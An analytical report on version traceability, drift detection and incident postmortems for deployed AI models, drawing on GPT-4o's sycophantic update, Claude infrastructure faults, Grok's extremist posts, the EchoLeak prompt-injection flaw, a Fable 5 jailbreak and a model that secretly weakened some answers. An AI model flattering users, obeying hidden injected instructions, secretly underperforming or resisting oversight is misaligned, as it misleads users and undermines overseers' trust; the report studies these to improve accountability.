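Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the user reports it three weeks later. To find out whether an update caused the bad advice, an investigator needs to know which snapshot, system prompt, filters and settings produced it. The investigator also needs to run that version and the previous one to see whether both give the same advice. People who investigate real incidents usually don't have these details, unlike researchers who test updates in experiments and choose the versions themselves.

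Rerunning the version involved in an incident may not reproduce the same answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several companies' copies of two open-weight models with copies they ran themselves, using a setting that always picks the most likely next word. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. Investigators therefore have to compare how often each version gives the dangerous advice, which can take thousands of attempts if the advice is rare.

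### From an incident to a safety evaluation

An investigator has to trace the incident report to the snapshot that was running, and that snapshot to the developer's safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the tests and the deployed system a chain of custody. Police use the term for the records showing that evidence in court is what they collected.

Tracing an incident to a version can fail at the start, because a chatbot user usually sees only a product name. It can also fail at the system card, which often gives results for a family of models instead of one snapshot. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, reports safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. API customers can choose a snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't link its scores to that name. If that snapshot recommended the dangerous dose, an outside investigator couldn't tell whether the published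 scores applied to it.

A snapshot's name also isn't enough to identify the system involved in an incident. Customers have to trust that the weights behind the name are the ones the developer tested, and the name doesn't specify the prompt or filters. Investigators also need to know which company was running the model. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI and Groq both host OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together discloses the numerical precision it uses.

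### How nine providers score

Abraham and Bucknall used 29 questions to score nine companies that sell access to their own models. The questions cover version names, changelogs, retirement policies, safety evaluations and outside monitoring. On average, the companies got 44.4% of the available points, with OpenAI at 62.2% and Meta at 21.6%. The companies did much better at publishing safety information than at linking it to a particular version.

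| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts dates or version numbers in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match an API response to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
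| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |

Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, and it meets this criterion only partly, because some of its results come from other internal snapshots. The last row covers only companies with a chatbot. OpenAI's `chat-latest` nearly meets that row's criterion, but it is an alias, so a customer who writes down the name hasn't recorded a fixed version.

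DeepSeek used the alias `deepseek-chat` for ten documented releases over nineteen months. If an incident report gave only this name and no date, investigators would have to consider all ten releases, plus any changes that DeepSeek didn't document.

Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but mostly to record launches and prices. Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the companies document changes in the behaviour of existing models, but the score beside that text is three out of nine. Only two companies flag changes relevant to safety.

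One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so another rater might have reached different totals. The zeros in the table are probably more reliable, because the researchers looked for counterexamples. The scorecard also measures only what outsiders can see. OpenAI, for example, may be able to trace incidents that outsiders can't, because it can use a conversation ID from a user's complaint to find its own logs.

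Outsiders who test the models themselves may face legal trouble. Six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit or could discourage benchmarking. Cohere scored highest on the scorecard, at 62.9%, but its terms explicitly ban benchmarking.

### What early studies of drift measured

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of changes in deployed models, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of its programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many users who already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse took the study as proof.

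*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the researchers had measured the model's behaviour, which fine-tuning can easily change, rather than its capability. An early version of the study had tested only prime numbers. The essay added 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that neither model was working out the answer. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime".

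Chen and colleagues later added their own randomly chosen non-primes and still found the large fall in accuracy. Many of these were even or ended in 5, and the March model could recognise those. The essay used only numbers without small factors, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

The objection is stronger for programming. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The model had become better at programming, but its formatting would still have broken any product that ran its output directly.

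Average scores also understated how much the answers changed. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was between right and wrong, 8.2% of answers got worse and 4.0% got better. If some went from one wrong answer to another, both figures would be lower. Negative flips, in which a right answer became wrong, therefore affected between 4.2% and 8.2% of questions.

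Chen and colleagues compared snapshots with different names, so their results show that updates can change behaviour a lot, but not that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed snapshot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a later study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. OpenAI could point that name to a new version. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A safety evaluation done at the time of the first test would have been misleading by then, and customers could not have told from the name that they needed to repeat it.

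### A simple measure of drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for comparing two versions of a system on the same set of requests:

drift = requests whose outcome changed ÷ all test requests.

An outcome here is the kind of action the system takes, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 requests to both versions of a chatbot.

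| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version answers** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version refuses** | 20 | 80 |

The refusal rate rises only from 10% to 11%, but 50 of the 1,000 outcomes are different, so the drift is 5%. Someone should read those 50 requests. If the 20 that only the new version answers are about making poisons, the update is dangerous even though the chatbot refuses more often overall.

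Some outcomes will change by chance even if the developer changes nothing. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, the March snapshot's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June snapshot's on 7.0%. A 5% drift might therefore reflect a real change in one model but only chance in another. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance.

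The main thing the drift statistic misses is a change in what answers contain. GPT-4o might have answered exactly the same requests before and after OpenAI's April 2025 update, in which case the drift would have been zero even though the model became much more flattering. Abbas and colleagues recommend also scoring answers for correctness, but that would catch flattery only if the scoring penalised it.

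### Detecting changes from outside

Customers can look for changes without the developer's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many answers to the same prompts from two sources, which can be two companies or one company on two dates. They then count how often pairs of answers have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word, in the same position:

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B.

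If two answers from the same source match in 10 positions on average, but answers from different sources match in only 8, the distance is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. To test whether chance could explain this distance, researchers can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate it. If random groups almost never differ by as much as 4, the sources are probably different.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as quantization 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as if the company had substituted another model. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is one of the company's co-founders.

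Cai and colleagues found that the same test detected quantization less than 20% of the time on smaller models. On larger ones, it did no better than chance when a company sent only a fifth of requests to the altered model. A staged rollout could look much the same from outside, so although it best protects users from a bad update, it may also make the update harder to detect.

A more sensitive method compares probabilities instead of text. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these numbers. The numbers vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages from two periods. In tests on five small open-weight models, the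 method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to track 189 services from ten companies for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable. The researchers asked some of the companies to explain. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

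The researchers tracked 19 services on OpenAI's own API for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. This is good evidence that OpenAI usually keeps its snapshots fixed, though it doesn't rule out a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per service per year. During the same months, the researchers detected a change in GPT-4o on Azure but none in the GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's API. A customer who knew only that a product used GPT-4o would have missed this difference.

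The method can't show what changed. A shift in the probabilities could come from new weights, a new system prompt or different computer chips, and a change of chips may not matter to users. The method also works only where companies return the probabilities, as 23% of the services on the marketplace OpenRouter did. Anthropic didn't offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. Tests of an API can also miss changes to the prompt or router in a chatbot, where most people would encounter a harmful update.

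Some customers can't assume they are using the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to maths and science questions that differed statistically from OpenAI's. According to the study, passing its test doesn't prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the answers it sampled. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a cheaper test that can also estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a different model. If a reseller's customer reports an incident, the investigator may need to run a test like this before blaming a developer's update.

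### Changes that a test can miss

A behavioural test can also miss a real change because of the settings it uses. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it correct and some subtly harmful. When set to reason before answering, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved the same after training on advice that was 75% harmful as it did after training on correct advice alone. Its behaviour became noticeably worse only when 90% of the advice was harmful.

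Kaplan then asked the same questions with reasoning switched off. The weights were unchanged, but the model now behaved steadily worse as the harmful share increased, because reasoning was no longer keeping the damage out of its answers.

This could easily mislead an investigator. Suppose a developer damages a model's weights in March and shortens its reasoning time in June to save money. The harmful answers appear in June, so the shorter reasoning looks like the cause. Restoring the old setting stops them, which seems to confirm the diagnosis, but the weights are still damaged and the harmful answers could return the next time someone changes the setting. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and in small models, so the effect may be weaker in commercial ones. Still, the result is a good reason to record the reasoning setting in every test and incident report, and to test models with reasoning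 both on and off.

Combining different kinds of behaviour into one score can hide a change too. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of misaligned behaviour. The overall score didn't change, but the scores for two of the seven, self-interest and resistance to human oversight, changed clearly.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two public collections of AI incidents, had 657 and 905 entries respectively in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone can submit an incident to either, but nobody has to, and there's no incentive to do so.

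Neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC has a field for the model's version. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists the fields in both. The AI Incident Database records a title, description and date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. AIAAIC has fields for the system's name and technology. A contributor could mention a version in the description, but researchers couldn't reliably sort incidents by it.

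Adding a field wouldn't be enough if contributors didn't know what to put in it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. Many entries come from news articles, and a journalist who sees a screenshot of a chatbot usually can't tell which model snapshot produced it.

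*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a format for reporting AI security incidents that includes a model version. Contributors would enter the identifier from the model card, the developer's published description of the model. That would often work for open-weight models. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives only the names of model families, so a contributor could fill in the field correctly without identifying a snapshot.

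In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that incident reports should give the exact model and system version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For agents, which can take actions such as sending emails, they say reports should also list the versions of any tools. They also argue that developers should keep fuller records for investigators, including the prompts, the model's reasoning and a log of what changed in each version.

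One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak private data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. But the public descriptions leave out the logs and the design of the defences, so outsiders can't determine exactly why Copilot followed the hidden instructions or how much risk remains after the fix.

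Developers may also delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a fault took 60 days to notice, the default logs from its first month would already be gone. Keeping every conversation for longer would put users' privacy at risk. But the names of the snapshot, prompt and filters reveal almost nothing about the user, so a developer could keep those for years after deleting the conversation.

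### What this means for studies of cadence

When incident reports don't give the model version, researchers have to match incidents to releases by date. This works much worse for developers that release often. Suppose a report places an incident within a 28-day period. If the developer releases a model every 170 days, there is about an 84% chance that no release falls within that period, which leaves only one possible version. If it releases one every 49 days, the chance is about 43%.

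Suppose a slow developer and a fast one each have 100 incidents. Researchers could match about 84 of the slow developer's incidents to a version, but only 43 of the fast one's. If they discarded the rest, the fast developer would seem to have caused about half as much harm. Unannounced updates would make the matching less accurate, since some incidents that seemed to have one possible version would really have several.

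Other errors could make fast releases look more dangerous. If researchers dated incidents by the report instead of the harm, they would blame some old faults on new versions. A developer that announced every prompt change would also have more recorded updates, and more incidents soon after one, than a developer that made as many changes without announcing them. Public incident counts therefore can't show whether releasing more often causes more harm, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

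A developer could do a much better study with its own logs. It could link each complaint to the exact version that produced the answer and calculate complaints per million conversations in the days and weeks after each release. It would need to count serious harms separately, because a flattering model might draw fewer complaints while doing more damage. Outside auditors could check the calculation without publishing anyone's conversations.

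### Making versions traceable

Some companies already provide parts of what investigators need. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. Customers can also keep using old versions through the API. Someone who recorded the code at the time of an incident could run the same version again months later.

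A hash doesn't prove that the host is running the file it identifies. Cai and colleagues suggest confirming this with a trusted execution environment, which runs the model in a protected part of the chip and gives customers evidence of which software and weights are inside. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. Customers would still need to trust the chip's manufacturer, and they would need a published hash of the evaluated model to compare with the one in use.

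Investigators also need access to old versions that the public can no longer use, since a company has good reason to remove a dangerous model from its API. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programmes, in which investigators might work at the company's offices or use a restricted connection. The company would have to preserve the old prompt, filters and tools as well as the weights, which might not reproduce the fault on their own.

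Prompts and filters are harder to publish because attackers could use the details to get around them. Abraham and Bucknall would require developers to log changes to them publicly, but a log needn't reveal what the prompts and filters contain. A developer could label each answer with a code identifying the combination of snapshot, prompt, filters and settings that produced it.

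## Case reports of AI updates that went wrong

A developer can often use its own logs to find the change that caused a fault, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published accounts of doing so. These accounts are the most detailed public evidence about why particular updates failed. But each company was explaining its own mistakes, so the dates it gives are probably more reliable than its explanations.

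### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI calls its regular revisions of ChatGPT's models "mainline updates". GPT-4o received one about every ten weeks in its first year. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. It added a new reward signal and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

The combined model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had doubts, mainly about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these doubts alone, and it chose to release it based on the users' response.

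The update began rolling out on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's effusive praise quickly became a joke on social media. OpenAI patched the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday, April 28. On Tuesday, Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying users were still waiting. The patch came about three days after the rollout began, and the full rollback took until about day five.

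The A/B test was unlikely to catch the flattery, however long it ran. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to score well.

A longer trial could have helped if OpenAI had measured something other than approval, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a month later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

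Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a section prohibiting flattery. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process.

In response, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy but didn't promise fewer updates. It said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. For some updates, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model first, which would lengthen the release process and provide a new kind of evidence.

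### Anthropic's overlapping faults, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two postmortems about periods when several faults made Claude worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, when faults affected Claude Code (the company's programming tool) and two related products.

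| Change | Start | Effect on users | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Aug 5, 2025 | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 30 days |
| Wrong setting on one type of chip | Aug 25, 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model |
| New code for choosing each token | Aug 25–26, 2025 | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and probably other models | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
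| Less reasoning by default | Mar 4, 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 34 days |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | Mar 26, 2026 | Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive | 15 days |
| Prompt limiting the length of answers | Apr 16, 2026 | Worse programming | 4 days |

The 2025 routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change.

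The complaints were also contradictory, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, later requests in that conversation usually went there too, while other users noticed nothing. The fault had started on the day Anthropic launched Opus 4.1, so an outsider who matched complaints to release dates could easily have blamed the launch.

An earlier workaround had hidden one of the other faults. Anthropic added it in December 2024 to deal with an error that sometimes discarded the most likely next token. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in how the system searched for likely tokens. The same prompt could now work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

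Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. On September 9 the log listed two faults as resolved, but three days later Anthropic found that one of them also affected Opus 3.

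Unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, might have caught some of these bugs sooner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who was struck by an apparent lack of them. Anthropic's published test for the token fault only printed the output, which helps an engineer who is already looking for the problem but doesn't automatically flag it.

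The 2026 faults show even more clearly that long testing can still miss problems. Anthropic spent several weeks testing the prompt that limited Claude Code's answers and saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the prompt.

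The fault that deleted Claude's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the fault harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The cut in default reasoning was deliberate. Anthropic had found that the cut made answers slightly worse but much faster, and reversed it because users preferred the better answers.

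By Anthropic's dates, only two of the three changes overlapped, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. The faulty prompt arrived six days after the other problems had been fixed. Users would still have experienced one long decline with a short break. The prompt shipped with Opus 4.7, so anyone who tried the new model in Claude Code during its first four days was judging it with the faulty prompt.

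Spacing these changes out would have made the faults easier to tell apart. A minimum interval between new models would have done little, because all six faults came from changes to the software, settings or prompts around the weights. Anthropic's remedies include slowing some of these changes down. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change has to run for a while before it is released more widely. It also said more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

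### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts.

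The behaviour stopped within hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain it. The company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the normal review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and made the prompt public.

Less than two months later, a worse failure followed two changes made within a few days of each other. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, a separate code change restored a set of old instructions. On Tuesday, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)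 describes neo-Nazi accounts goading it further. Sixteen hours after Monday's change, xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

Accounts of the cause differ. NPR linked the posts to the weekend instruction, which xAI removed on Tuesday. xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blamed the old instructions. After running experiments to isolate the responsible lines, it concluded that they included an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which made Grok echo extremists.

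The timing fits xAI's explanation better, because the trouble peaked the day after the old instructions returned. But both sets of instructions were in place that day and could have reinforced each other. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed, so the same prompt might have done less harm with another model.

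Neither failure involved a new model, although xAI was due to release one the day after the July posts. Before changing the prompt, xAI could have replayed a few hundred hostile conversations with the new instructions and read the answers. That would have taken hours and probably exposed the July fault.

A longer wait would not have prevented the May failure if the person responsible could skip it as easily as the review. xAI needed a technical control that stopped any one person from changing the prompt without someone else's approval. xAI had already promised stronger checks before the July change, so either that change did not go through them or the reviewers missed the danger.

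### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organisations could use for cyber defence, but its safeguards are much stronger. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around them, but none found a universal jailbreak.

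Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the safeguards. With it, they got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on Friday, June 12, to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check people's nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

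Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow and said it was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It also said the order gave no details of the government's concern. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 would return as soon as possible.

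*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but other researchers can check these claims by running the same models. The comparison is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, though Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the model's unique cyber abilities.

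Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline.

Another problem with the same launch took about a day to resolve. One page of Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would secretly give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. People learned of the policy from this disclosure. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes the backlash from researchers, after which the company apologised and agreed to make the limits visible.

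Another month of red-teaming might have found Amazon's technique, but Anthropic expected some narrow jailbreaks to remain however long it tested. Giving more outside companies the safeguarded version before launch might have worked better, because the public wouldn't yet have depended on it. An agreed scale for jailbreak severity could also have shortened the dispute. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

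### Causes and speed of repair

The table below gives a judgement on each possible cause. Times run from the release of the faulty change.

| Case | Too little time? | Wrong test? | Too many changes at once? | No effective review? | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Only for slow effects | Yes | Yes | No, but OpenAI overruled its testers | 3 days to patch, about 5 to roll back |
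| Claude, 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | 3 to 30 days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 4 to 34 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Probably | 16 hours to switch off |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Possibly | No | No | No | 3 days to withdraw, 22 to restore |

Too little time was not clearly the main cause of any of these failures. It may have contributed to some, but the developers of GPT-4o and Claude Code tested for the wrong things. Longer intervals would have helped most if developers had used them to try different tests or to release changes separately.

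Developers made repairs fastest when the fault was obvious and they could switch something off. Grok's posts were public and shocking, so xAI acted within a day. Anthropic's routing fault lasted a month, mostly because the company hadn't recognised it. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 but took another two weeks to get it to every platform.

### What failures alone can't show

All of these cases became public because something went wrong. OpenAI had made other major updates to GPT-4o without a comparable scandal, and Anthropic and xAI have presumably changed many prompts and settings without harm. To work out a failure rate, researchers would need to count the uneventful changes too. They would also need to compare these companies with a developer that releases rarely, since all three were changing their products often.

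Public failures are also unusually easy to notice. Anyone can post a screenshot of extravagant praise, a Nazi slogan or a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence. A model that became slightly worse at spotting dangerous combinations of medicines would attract much less attention. These cases therefore probably make detection look faster than it usually is.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers were right to feel uneasy about the April update, but they may have felt the same about earlier updates that turned out fine. If testers object to half of all updates, blocking a launch whenever they object would stop many harmless ones. OpenAI could check how well testers' objections predict problems by comparing their comments on past updates with what happened after release.

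User complaints are not a reliable measure of faults. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated reports that its programming tool was getting worse. The team found some smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Anthropic's users had made similar complaints a few months earlier, and in that case there was a series of distinct faults.

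### Does fast repair justify fast release?

Supporters of fast releases can also cite these cases. OpenAI's tests missed the model's flattery, but two days of widespread use revealed it, and most users had the old model back within a week. If no practical test would have found the fault, a longer delay would only have postponed the failure. A company that frequently updates its product also has the staff, tools and practice to repair it at short notice, even on a Sunday night.

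Releasing early can be cautious if the developer starts with strict safeguards and loosens them later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter for biology requests, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to allow more harmless requests. Anthropic says waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The filter's early mistakes were mostly to block legitimate questions, which is frustrating but much safer than helping someone make a weapon.

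Faster repair cuts users' exposure to a fault by a smaller share when the fault takes longer to notice. Suppose a developer makes 12 changes a year and each has a 10% chance of being faulty, so users face an average of 1.2 faults a year. If the developer noticed every fault immediately, repairing it in 3 days instead of 10 would cut users' exposure from 12 days a year to 3.6, or by 70%. If every fault took 30 days to notice, the same faster repair would cut exposure from 48 days to about 40, or by less than 20%. Anthropic would have gained more in August 2025 from noticing the routing fault earlier than from repairing it faster.

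An AI developer that changed its models only a few times a year could still repair them quickly if it kept a route for urgent fixes, like Mozilla's. It would have to practise using it, or it might find out during an emergency that the old version no longer worked with the rest of the product. Even a quick repair can't help people who have already read Grok's posts or made decisions on GPT-4o's advice.

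Hurried repairs can cause new faults as well. Three of Anthropic's six faults came from attempts to fix other problems: the token error, the long delays in Claude Code and Opus 4.7's wordy answers. In an emergency, going back to a version that people have already used is usually safer than writing a new fix. The developer can then test the new fix as carefully as any other change.

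## Rules that tie a release to testing

Three main kinds of rule can make developers test a changed model. A minimum time guarantees testers a certain number of days before release. A fixed interval requires a new assessment every few months, whether or not anything has changed. A trigger requires a new assessment after a particular kind of change, such as a large gain in hacking ability.

Suppose a developer tests its model on January 1, and a week later ships an update that makes it much better at hacking. If the rule requires testing every six months, the developer doesn't have to test the model again until July. A rule triggered by capability gains should require testing before the update ships, but only if the developer notices the improvement and agrees that it is big enough to count. A four-week minimum for testing would give testers a reasonable amount of time, but another rule has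 to settle which updates need testing, since small changes such as a reworded prompt shouldn't require a four-week wait.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing a "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) explains how to meet these duties and combines all three designs. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, and developers that don't sign must do so another way.

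Before a model reaches the EU market, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and decide that the risks are acceptable. It justifies this decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for releasing the model. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing time per answer, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a new full assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. For other causes, such as an incident, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

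Under this trigger, the developer compares the changed model with the case it made in its report, not just with the previous version, so a long run of small changes should eventually count. But the developer decides which changes are material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have a subtle effect, so it might well have concluded that the update didn't qualify. Flattery also isn't one of the four risks that every developer must assess (mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to public mental health, but they have more discretion over those.

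The fixed interval is six months and applies to a developer's most capable models on the market. The developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed.

To count as similarly safe, a model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
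- Its scores on quick benchmarks are no higher than the older model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A similarly safe model still needs an assessment, though the developer can reuse any parts of an earlier one that remain valid. The developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of the report.

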